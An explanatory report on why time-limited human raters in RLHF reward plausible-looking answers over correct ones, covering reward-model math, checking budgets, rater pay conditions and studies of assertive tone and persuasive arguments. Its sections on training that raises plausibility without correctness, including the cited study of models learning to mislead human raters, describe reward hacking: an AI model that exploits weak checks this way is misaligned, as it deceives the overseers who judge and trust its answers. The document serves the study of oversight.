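# When raters cannot check an answer: plausibility in place of correctness in preference labels

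## What a preference label is taken to mean

A preference label records a rater's judgment of which of two or more answers from an AI model is best, or of how good a single answer is. The rater may be a crowdworker, a contractor or a specialist. AI developers collect many such labels and train a reward model to predict them. They then train the model that writes the answers, known as the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. It is now one of several stages in training a language model.

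RLHF relies on the assumption that the answer a rater prefers is the better one. When a question has a right answer, this assumption holds only if the rater can find out which answer is right.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a request for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's answer tested whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". This is insecure because it lets through a file in a directory called /safedir-old, as well as a link inside /safedir that points to a file somewhere else.

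Suppose a rater has five minutes to compare this answer with a correct one. The correct function follows links to their real location and compares the path directory by directory. It is longer, and it comes with a note that its behavior on Windows is somewhat uncertain. The wrong function is six lines long, with neat comments and an assurance that access is now secure. The rater reads both and runs each on a file inside /safedir and on one plainly outside. Both functions handle these files correctly, and she prefers the shorter one.

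One more run, on a path in /safedir-old, would have exposed the error in seconds, but she had to think of trying it. A check is an act that could show an answer to be wrong, such as running code, redoing a step of a calculation or opening a cited source. Her two runs were checks too, but weak ones, because neither could reveal this error. Once she had run the checks she thought of, she could judge the answer only by its plausibility, which is how right an answer looks to someone who has not checked it.

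### From labels to a trained model

An early plain account of the procedure is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), whose subject is a model that summarises posts from the website Reddit. The researchers began with a model that they had already fine-tuned on example summaries, and then went through these steps:

1. They sampled several summaries of each post, from the current policy, from earlier versions and from other sources, and sent them to raters in pairs.
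2. The raters picked the better summary in each pair.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on the choices. Given a post and a summary, it predicts the log odds that the summary is the better one, "as judged by our labelers".
4. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output as the reward.

In the last step, developers usually penalize the model for drifting too far from its starting version, because the reward model is reliable only on text roughly like its training data. The datasets need not be enormous. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for chat models, used comparisons for 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he is still revising. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also a textbook,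 describes production RLHF as a continuing process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

People are asked to compare answers rather than write them because comparing is usually quicker and easier, as Lambert points out and McAleese and colleagues do too. This is hard to dispute for a summary or a poem. For the /safedir function, only the judgement the rater actually made was easier than writing the answer. To establish that the short function is wrong, she needs much of the knowledge required to write the correct one. McAleese and colleagues expect the advantage of comparing to disappear as models improve, until even experienced experts cannot reliably assess the output, and they call this a fundamental limitation of RLHF.

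The policy learns only from the reward model's scores, on prompts for which no person may ever have compared two answers. If the reward model has learned from a few thousand labels to give higher scores to short, confident code, that bias will shape the policy's answers to every programming question in the training set.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which also serves to turn the results of chess games into ratings of players. Each answer gets a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

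P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher, 88% if two points higher, and 95% if three. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each label, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. The loss is 0.13 if the model scored that answer two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scored it two points below, which leads to a larger correction.

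The formula can also be used to estimate scores from choices. Suppose 100 raters compare the two /safedir functions and 70 prefer the insecure one. The best-fitting scores put the insecure function ahead by log(70/30), or about 0.85 points. Adding another thousand raters with the same five minutes would make that estimate more precise, but the insecure function would still score higher.

The formula makes fairly strong assumptions about raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C; a single number captures everything that matters about an answer; the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two such numbers; and judgements are independent across pairs and don't depend on who the rater is. The guide adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement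 Learning* (2024) describes the one that matters most for correctness, which is that RLHF treats raters' judgements as scores centred on the answers' real scores. This means raters may err in either direction but are right on average. If most of them favour the tidy function, their average score no longer matches the real one.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to rank answers in the right order, so the formula's scores need not be accurate. A correct function chosen by 55 of 100 raters still ranks above an insecure one, as it would if 95 chose it. But if most raters prefer the insecure version, the ranking is wrong. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while data from AI judges has low noise and high bias. He also warns that human labels have biases,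 including a preference for long answers and flattery, so the rule is best read as a comparison with AI judges. Whether human labels have low bias on questions of correctness has to be measured.

A label also omits much of what the rater knew. Some interfaces ask how much better one answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a simple choice before training. The label also leaves out the reason for the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this omission as a source of spurious correlations, because the reward model is trained on which answer won without the qualities that decided it, and these have to be inferred from patterns across many labels. A rater who chose the short function because it was easier to read, and had no opinion about its security, produces the same label as one who tested it and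 believed it safe.

### Correctness, verdict and prediction

Correctness, the rater's verdict and the reward model's score are easy to confuse. Correctness is whether an answer is right by a standard that does not depend on anyone's impression of it. The rater's verdict is what a particular person says about the answer, given the time and tools available. The reward model's score is a prediction of that verdict. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using the symbols R*, R^human and R^train. They track how correctness and human verdicts change when a policy is trained on the reward model's predictions.

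Researchers can't always observe correctness directly, so they score raters against a reference verdict, the best judgement available. For questions about a long text, Wen and colleagues used the answer that three to five people had settled on without a time limit. For programs, they used sets of automatic tests, averaging 34 per problem. The raters they were testing had three minutes for a question and ten for a program. A reference verdict can also be wrong, but it has to come from a better procedure than the one being tested. Reference verdicts also cost more to produce, which is why developers don't just train on them.

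A buyer of labels should distinguish between the reward model's score, the raters' verdicts and correctness, because improving each match takes a different remedy. More labels and a larger reward model bring the score closer to the raters' verdicts but don't make those verdicts more correct. A reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would score an insecure function higher whenever they preferred it, and testing the model on fresh labels from the same raters would not reveal the fault.

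### Counting a rater's errors

Suppose raters judge 200 answers one at a time, and a reference verdict later shows that 80 were wrong. The counts below are invented.

| | Rater judged it wrong | Rater judged it correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Correct answers | 18 | 102 | 120 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that raters judge wrong, here 48 of 80, or 60%. The false acceptance rate, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that raters judge correct, here 32 of 80, or 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that raters judge wrong, here 18 of 120, or 15%. Overall accuracy, at 75%, is the least informative of these figures, because a rater who approved every answer without reading it would still reach 60% accuracy with a catch rate of zero.

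Buyers often want to know what share of accepted answers are wrong, which none of these rates gives. In the table, that share is 32 of 134, or 24%. If the policy improved until only 20 of the 200 answers were wrong, and the raters stayed as careful as before, the share would fall to 5%. Of the 39 answers the raters flagged, 27 would be correct.

Studies also differ in what they count. Some put known mistakes into answers and count how many the raters find. This is stricter than counting rejected answers, because a rater can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. Results also depend on how a study treats doubt. Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that an answer was correct and counted anything up to 50% as a rejection, so a rater who could not decide about a wrong answer was counted as catching it.

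Preference labels are mostly comparisons. Suppose the rater in the table compares a correct answer with a wrong one, judging each independently at the same error rates. In 51% of pairs she accepts the correct answer and rejects the wrong one, and in 6% she does the opposite. In the remaining 43% she accepts both or rejects both, and must choose between them on some other basis. If she tosses a coin for these pairs, about 28% of all her labels favour the wrong answer. If she picks the neater answer, and that is always the wrong one, the figure rises to 49%. So a rater who seldom mistakes a correct answer for a wrong one can still produce labels that are barely better than chance, depending on how she decides the pairs where she accepts or rejects both.

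### Answers with a fact of the matter

All of this concerns answers that can be wrong. Lambert contrasts two poems about an optimistic goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States. A rater who prefers the first poem has made no mistake that checking or more time could reveal. The same is true of tone, warmth and much of layout. Plausibility cannot replace correctness in labels on these matters, because there is no correct answer, though the labels raise other difficulties, such as whose taste they represent.

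Many answers involve both taste and fact, but a single preference label covers the whole answer. A letter explaining a tax rule, for example, can be kind or curt, and it can also misstate the rule. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative, and that a model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong.

Developers pay raters to judge answers that can be right or wrong, though they may use preference labels mainly to teach style and leave correctness to other methods. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, but he also reports that buyers of preference data must book raters for mathematics and coding weeks ahead. McAleese and colleagues used models trained to criticise answers to help find hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". Most of the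 tasks with these errors did not involve code.

### Human judgement in training in 2026

Automatic checks have replaced raters for much of mathematics and programming. A program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests, and the result is the reward. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with rewards from such checks, or from scoring guides called rubrics, as a standard stage of training. Training on preferences is also possible without raters. For *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a model that handles text, images, audio and video, NVIDIA sorted candidate answers to visual tasks into accepted and rejected according to whether the outcome was correct.

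Where no such test exists, developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI model applies to each answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that training then depends heavily on the quality of that AI judge. AI models also supply many plain preference labels, which cost far less than human ones. The leading developers have not made public how they mix AI and human labels, though Lambert writes that they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

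Meanwhile, people have moved to an earlier point in the process. Experts working for Surge AI, a data company, built the tasks in the Nemotron 3.5 Super study, which covered software engineering, tool use, charts and business documents. An expert who builds such a task decides once what will count as a good answer, and a program or an AI judge then applies that standard to every attempt. Raters who compare finished answers still judge questions of taste, as well as questions that have a right answer but no easy automatic test, such as whether a summary of a contract leaves out a clause that matters, or whether a cited study supports the sentence that cites it.

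## Comparing the time a check takes with the time raters get

To check whether a study supports the sentence that cites it, a rater has to find the study and read the relevant part. Whoever commissions the labels can estimate beforehand how many such checks a rater will have time for. They can list what could be wrong in a typical answer, estimate how many minutes each check takes, and compare the total with the time budget, which is the number of minutes a rater is allowed or paid to spend on one item.

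In a hypothetical example, a 500-word answer makes 20 factual claims that take an average of two minutes each to check, so checking them all takes 40 minutes. The rater has 15 minutes. After she spends two minutes reading the answer, she has 13 left, enough to check six claims. If exactly one claim is false, and it is equally likely to be any of the 20, she has a 30% chance of checking it.

If she has to compare two such answers, reading them takes four minutes, which leaves 11 minutes to check 40 claims. She can finish five checks, so if one claim is false, her chance of checking it falls to 12.5%.

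In general, the share of claims she can check is

share checked = (T − R) / (c × n)

where T is the time budget, R the time she needs for reading and for writing up her verdict, c the average time per check and n the number of claims. The table applies this to the same invented answers, counting only finished checks.

| Time budget | One answer, 20 claims | Two answers, 40 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0 checks, 0% | 0 checks, 0% |
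| 5 minutes | 1 check, 5% | 0 checks, 0% |
| 15 minutes | 6 checks, 30% | 5 checks, 12.5% |
| 30 minutes | 14 checks, 70% | 13 checks, 32.5% |
| 60 minutes | 20 checks, 100% | 28 checks, 70% |

Suppose the rater prefers the sound answer whenever she finds the false claim in the other one, and picks at random when she doesn't. With 15 minutes per pair, she picks the sound answer 56% of the time. To reach 90%, she would have to check 32 of the 40 claims, which takes 68 minutes including the reading. At $20 an hour, this raises the price of a label from $5 to about $23.

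Hiring more raters for 15 minutes each is a poor substitute for giving one rater more time. If eight raters each check five of the 40 claims at random, there is a 34% chance that none of them checks the false one. The eight use 120 minutes in total, while one rater could check all 40 claims in 84. If one of the eight finds the false claim, most of the others probably have not, so a majority vote can go against her.

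### What changes the estimate

The rater's chance of catching an error depends on how many the answer contains. With two false claims among the 20, the 15-minute rater has a 52% chance of checking at least one of them, and with five the chance is 87%. She will therefore catch most answers with several false claims but pass most of those with only one. If a better policy makes fewer mistakes per answer, her catch rate falls even though she works the same way as before.

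Comparing two answers often takes less time than the table implies, because their claims overlap. If two answers of 20 claims each share 15, only the other ten, five in each answer, can make one more accurate than the other, and she can check half of those in 11 minutes. She won't catch a false claim that both answers make, but she couldn't have penalised it anyway with a label that only ranks the two.

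The two-minute average also hides large differences between claims. For example, the answer might contain eight names and dates that take one minute each to check, eight figures that take two minutes each, and four claims that rest on a cited study and take four minutes each. A rater who starts with the quickest checks can get through ten claims, half the answer, in her 13 minutes without opening any of the studies.

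A buyer can replace the invented numbers by asking a competent person to check ten or twenty typical answers in full and timing each check. The resulting estimate still overstates how well a rater can check answers, because it assumes that every check gives the right verdict. But it understates this if she has a good sense of which claims look suspicious and starts with them.

### When a check can stop early

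One input that gives the wrong result, such as the path in /safedir-old, is enough to show that a program is wrong. Successful runs are much weaker evidence that it is correct, because a program that fails on 5% of inputs will pass ten randomly chosen tests about 60% of the time.

Factual answers have the same asymmetry. A rater who checks the 20 claims in random order and stops at the false one needs 21 minutes on average. An answer with no false claim takes her the full 40, because she has to check every claim. A short time limit therefore weakens verdicts of "correct" more than verdicts of "wrong". If half of all answers contain one false claim and the rest contain none, checking six claims and finding no error lowers the chance that an answer contains a false claim only from 50% to 41%.

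Proofs are even harder to check. A rater can stop if she finds a false step, but to accept a proof she has to examine every step, because a single gap leaves the theorem unproved. Looking for a counterexample may not help, since the proof of a true theorem can still have a gap. After reading every line, she can report that she found no gap, but she can't show that there is none unless someone has written the proof in a formal language that software can check. By contrast, she can check a proposed solution to an equation in seconds by substituting it into the equation.

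Omissions are like proofs in this respect. A rater has to read the contract to confirm that a summary of it leaves out nothing important. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a worker at Telus, a company that supplies raters to Google, described an extreme case in which raters get five minutes' pay to review a YouTube video for rule violations, even if the video lasts three hours. Five minutes is enough if a violation comes early, but confirming that a three-hour video has none would take three hours at normal speed, and five minutes covers less than 3% of it.

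### Time limits that raters describe

Most of what is publicly known about how much time raters get comes from workers, leaked instructions and lawsuits. Alba (2023) reported in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, for Bloomberg, that contractors had as little as three minutes to audit some answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Some of the contractors earned $14 an hour. The answers covered subjects ranging from medication doses to state laws, in which the contractors had no particular expertise.

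Google's guidelines required these raters to make sure that answers contained no inaccurate or misleading information. But raters could rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search, and they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when assessing helpfulness. One sample answer, to the question of who Michael Jackson is, dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines classed this error as minor. That is defensible as a judgement of helpfulness, but a rater has to find an error before she can class it as minor, and checking a date takes the same time whether or not the date matters.

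Google replied that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other qualities. Three minutes may well be enough to rate those. The company also said that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and were only one way it promoted accuracy. Ed Stackhouse, a contractor employed by Appen, said an automatic system flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews.

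Google has kept to this position. In December 2024 it told Engadget that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work (*Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*). The statement was prompted by a rule that raters at GlobalLogic, another supplier, should no longer skip unfamiliar topics. A spokesperson said much the same when the Guardian reported that GlobalLogic raters were under pressure to work faster. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* reports that one of these raters was working on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

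If the statements are accurate, these ratings measure a finished system and do not go straight into a reward model, so it would be a mistake to cite the three-minute limit as the time budget behind Gemini's training labels. The statements don't include who supplies those labels or how long they get. The ratings can still do harm, because a company that uses them to choose between versions of a model may pick the one whose answers look more convincing. The comparison between the time a check takes and the time raters get is also the same whether a rating is used for measurement or training.

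The best survey figures come from a report by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company Alphabet, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, employed by 28 suppliers, and interviewed 15 of them. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of that group said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for lack of time at least occasionally, and 33% did so frequently every week.

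The survey's organisers recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. The sample covers search ratings and content moderation as well as the comparison of chatbot answers. "More than half" of 69% of 160 people is at least 56 people. The figures are good evidence that many raters work under time limits they consider too short, but only weak evidence of how common this is in the industry.

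In the interviews, a contractor on Google projects described checking facts all day, with five minutes for each task and close monitoring of the time. A former worker for Outlier, the platform through which Scale AI hires raters, described projects with an average of five minutes per task, where some tasks required reading an essay-length text, grading it and writing feedback. Five minutes is enough time to check one claim in the 500-word answer above. If a 100-word answer contains four claims, the rater can check two of them in that time.

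Raters also have to write feedback in the time they have for checking. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes the work of contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. They read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique a set of answers. The instructions define an excellent answer as accurate, among other things. If the set contains four 500-word answers, reading them takes eight minutes. If the summary and critiques take another ten, the rater has spent 18 minutes before checking any of the 80 claims in the answers.

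### How pay sets the real budget

The time a buyer specifies for an item may differ from the time the rater can afford to spend on it. The next table gives a rater's hourly earnings under three invented payment schemes, each equivalent to $20 an hour for someone who takes exactly 15 minutes per item. The last row is for a rater who checks every claim in one 500-word answer.

| Minutes on the item | Hourly pay, capped at 15 minutes | $5 per item | Hourly pay, but the task expires after 15 minutes |
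|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20 | $60 | $20 |
| 15 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| 42 | $7 | $7 | $0 |

Under all three pay schemes, the thorough rater's pay falls by almost two thirds or more. A fixed price per item also triples the earnings of someone who reads quickly and checks nothing. Capped hourly pay doesn't reward speed in this way, but raters earn nothing for time spent after the fifteenth minute.

The Telus worker who reviewed videos said that a five-minute task paid for five minutes even if it took ten. Workers said that on some Outlier projects, a task expired at its maximum time, such as an hour, and they got nothing for it. A rater who first suspects an error 55 minutes into a one-hour task has a good reason to submit the verdict she already has.

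A better-paid specialist described similar terms to the news site bianet, which reported in 2026 on a communications expert it calls Victoria. An agency that recruits professionals had hired her for a leading AI developer's project. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she received no pay for assignments that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at about the same time. Her billing fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours in her last two weeks. This is one anonymous account, and it doesn't give the time allowed before or after the cut.

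Several lawsuits against Scale AI allege that workers lost pay when tasks ran past a time limit. In one, described in New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), a former Outlier worker claimed that the company recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then reduced or refused payment when their work exceeded set time limits. In another, reported by Gazetteer SF, the plaintiff alleged that each task had a paid allotment of time and that work beyond it was unpaid. Scale disputed the claims that led to a $12.5 million settlement, according to the law firm King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. A San Francisco court has preliminarily approved the settlement, which covers people who worked for Scale from California between December 2020 and February 2026. The settlement does not establish whether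 the allegations were true.

Supervisors can shorten the time raters get for a task without changing the pay. One contractor told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the man in charge of the Google rating projects said at a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". Unpaid waiting adds to the pressure. Two thirds of the survey's respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received pay for time when no tasks were available. If raters are paid per item and tasks run out quickly, the rater who finishes first gets the next one.

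A buyer needs to know what happens to raters' pay and standing when they go over the time limit. If a contract allows 30 minutes per item but the supplier stops paying raters after 15, the buyer in effect gets 15. Average times will also look reassuring when overruns are unpaid, because few raters will exceed the limit and those who do may not record the extra time.

### Raters who use less time than they have

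More time only helps if raters use it to check answers. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. All three said that reviewers must not use AI, and two said that people had lost their jobs for doing so. One contractor admitted using AI and provided what appeared to be a termination letter. This contractor described joyless work and needing "a little boost", so the account doesn't show that time pressure was the cause. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it finds using one.

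A label made in this way may be better or worse than the rater's own judgement, but the buyer has paid for a person's opinion and received a model's output. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Giving raters more time per item would not improve labels made like that.

Reviewers on the OpenAI projects treat very fast work as one sign of AI use. Buyers can also look for very fast work in any batch of labels if they have the time spent on each item. Two 500-word answers take about four minutes to read, so a rater who submits a verdict after two minutes has probably not read both, let alone checked them. A long time is harder to interpret because the clock also runs while a rater is away from her desk. If the buyer asks her to record which claims she checked and where, the buyer can verify that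 record, though writing it takes some of her time.

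## How raters judge what they have not checked

A rater must judge the whole answer, including the parts she did not check. In the time-budget examples, she chose at random when her checks found nothing. Real raters have impressions, which may favour either answer.

### Checks that settle the question

Suppose one of two answers is right and the other is wrong. With probability v, the rater completes a decisive check, which reveals which is which. Otherwise she goes by impression, which picks the right answer with probability q. The probability that her label is right is

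P(label is right) = v + (1 − v)q

The table applies this formula to the two 500-word answers with one false claim among 40. A check is decisive if it covers the false claim.

| Minutes per pair | v | Right labels if q = 0.3 | Right labels if q = 0.5 | Right labels if q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 15 | 12.5% | 39% | 56% | 74% |
| 30 | 32.5% | 53% | 66% | 80% |
| 60 | 70% | 79% | 85% | 91% |

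With 15 minutes per pair, 39% of labels are correct if the wrong answer tends to look better, and 74% if the right answer does. Doubling the time adds only 6 to 14 percentage points. When time is short, how the answers look therefore affects accuracy more than a few extra minutes do.

If q is below 0.5, most labels are wrong whenever v is below (0.5 − q)/(1 − q). This threshold is 0.17 if q is 0.4, 0.29 if q is 0.3, and 0.44 if q is 0.1. For example, if 100 raters compare the two /safedir functions, none of them tries a path in /safedir-old, and 70 prefer the insecure function, then v is zero and q is 0.3.

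An average q can hide such cases. If impressions are right 90% of the time on half the pairs and 10% of the time on the other half, the average is 0.5, the same as a coin toss, even though 90% of the unchecked labels on the second half favour the wrong answer. Raters may also check those pairs least, since a convincing answer gives them little reason to be suspicious.

### Checks that are only evidence

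Many checks don't settle anything. A few successful test runs or a quick web search make an answer more likely to be right, and a careful rater combines this evidence with the answer's appearance:

estimate of correctness = λ × (result of the check) + (1 − λ) × κ × (plausibility)

Correctness here is a matter of degree, such as the share of an answer's claims that are true. The formula expresses correctness and plausibility as distances above or below the average answer, on a common scale. The factor κ is how well plausibility has predicted correctness. If κ is 0.5, answers that looked one unit more plausible have been half a unit more correct on average.

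The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the check gets noisier. In the standard statistical model with normally distributed errors, λ = τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance in correctness among answers that look equally plausible and σ² is the variance of the check's error. With a perfect check, λ is 1 and how plausible the answer looks has no effect on the estimate. If there is no check, λ is 0 and the estimate depends only on how plausible the answer looks. If the check's error variance is four times τ², λ is 0.2.

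With λ = 0.2 and κ = 0.5, the rater puts a weight of 0.2 on the check and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on plausibility. The check's errors cancel out over many labels, which leaves a weight of 0.2 on correctness. Suppose answer A is one unit above average in correctness and one unit below average in plausibility, and answer B is the reverse. On average, A gets an estimate of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 and B gets +0.2, so the rater tends to prefer the less correct answer.

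This is still the sensible way for one reader to judge one answer. If the answers she sees are like those she learned κ from, no other weighting of the same two pieces of evidence has a smaller average squared error. She will be wrong about answers like B, but a reader who ignored how answers look would be wrong more often overall.

The reasoning fails once a developer trains a model to raise plausibility alone. The rater's estimate rises by 0.4 when an answer looks one unit more plausible with no change in its facts, but by only 0.2 when it is one unit more correct and looks the same. Training on these labels therefore rewards plausibility twice as much as correctness. The extra plausibility now comes with no extra correctness, so 0.5 is the wrong value of κ for the new answers. The rater can't discover this from the answers. Someone has to show her reference verdicts, or at least tell her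 that the model can now make answers look more plausible without making them more correct.

Employers seem to rely less on tailored applications now that language models can write them. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that employers on Freelancer.com were willing to pay considerably more for workers with customised applications before language models arrived, but not afterwards. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied a large freelancing platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between how closely a letter fitted the job and whether the employer called back immediately fell by 52%, with a larger fall among experienced employers. Employers turned to workers' past jobs instead, but a rater comparing two answers from the same model has no such record to consult.

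### Assertive answers and factual errors

A language model can sound confident even when it is wrong. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how a confident tone affects raters' search for errors. The researchers had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and added hidden instructions to vary the style. One instruction asked for caution and uncertainty, another for authority and persuasion, and two others for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers then marked which of the 1,500 answers contained any of seven kinds of error, including factual errors. The researchers annotated 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the percentage of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

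| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers marked | Researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers marked factual errors more than three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, but the researchers found errors half as often in the cautious answers. Anyone relying on the crowdworkers' labels would wrongly conclude that the assertive answers were more accurate. Complex language had no comparable effect on the crowdworkers.

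The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The workers earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read two answers and consider all seven kinds of error, so they probably looked up very little.

The researchers' own figures are imprecise. If they spread their 300 answers evenly, they annotated about 60 in each style, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. They also concede that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, so the styles differed in more than tone. None of this explains why the crowdworkers marked so few errors in the assertive answers. But dividing 2.2 by 24.6 doesn't give the share of errors they caught, because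 the two percentages cover different sets of answers and the crowdworkers may have marked some errors that weren't there.

Raters' general impression of an answer affects their judgment even when they are asked specifically about its facts. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and his co-authors sometimes showed an answer beneath a prompt it was not written for. This made the answer irrelevant but did not change whether its facts were true, yet crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these answers. A separate group scored the overall quality of the 900 answers from 1 to 5, and factual errors lowered these scores much less than refusals did.

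In the experiment on style, assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Raters may have preferred an assertive tone, or better answers may have struck them as more assertive, and the correlation alone can't show which.

### Arguments for a wrong answer

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, and people can find reasons for a wrong answer persuasive even on subjects they know well. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 questions from two tests of common sense, such as where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. They paired each question with the answer the test counts as correct and with one wrong answer, which made 200 question–answer pairs. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer.

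Raters scored each answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each answer with the supporting argument, five with the opposing one and five with both. The researchers compared these scores with ratings from an earlier study, in which raters saw no arguments.

Supporting arguments raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 points on the first test and 0.45 on the second. They lowered the average rating of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44. The researchers suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious. The gap between correct and wrong answers shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03 on the first test and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the second. Showing both arguments widened the gap to 1.46 points on the second test but not on the first, where it was 0.97.

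Even with a supporting argument, the wrong answers scored 2.81 and 2.86 on average, well below the correct ones. On common-sense questions, raters still favour the right answer, though by less when a wrong one comes with an argument. The effect could be larger on technical subjects, where raters have less knowledge to weigh against an argument, but the study did not test this. The study also has no standard of correctness independent of plausibility, because its correct answers are the ones people normally find most plausible, so it measures how far text can shift an impression.

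### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used questions with known answers, both multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and trivia questions. They chose the questions so that the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

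The participants' estimates measured little besides how plausible the model's answers seemed, because the participants had little other information. In the trivia experiments, they were told not to look anything up. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

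In one experiment, 179 people saw answers with long explanations, short explanations, or none. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Answers with no explanation had about nine words, giving only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none.

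They did not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions, where 0.5 is chance. A statistical test moderately favoured no difference between the two. This probability is similar to q in the partial-checking formula, except that the two answers usually belong to different questions. If q were 0.54, the rater with 15 minutes per pair would get 60% of her labels right, against 56% if she tossed a coin for the pairs she could not settle by checking.

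Palta and her co-authors, by contrast, found that an argument's length was almost unrelated to how far it moved a rating. The two results are compatible because Steyvers and his co-authors deliberately varied length, comparing nine words with about a hundred. Palta's common-sense arguments all came from the same model and the same kind of prompt, so their lengths probably varied much less. Other visible signs of effort, such as the number of citations, may impress raters in the same way as length.

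### When looks are a good guide

Plausibility is a useful signal when correct answers usually look better than wrong ones. If they do in 90% of pairs, raters who judge by plausibility alone will get 90% of their labels right. Plausibility may be this reliable when a weak model makes obvious mistakes, such as summarising the wrong article or writing a program that doesn't start.

In human writing, specific detail is a fairly good sign of knowledge. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use* (Bower, Han and colleagues, 2024), 100 people described pictures on topics such as basketball or famous authors and took a quiz on each topic. Another 160 people read descriptions by two of the writers and guessed which one had scored higher on the quiz. They were right 65% of the time after reading one description from each writer and 74% after reading twelve.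 By comparison, the writers' scores on half of the quiz predicted who scored higher on the other half only 79% of the time.

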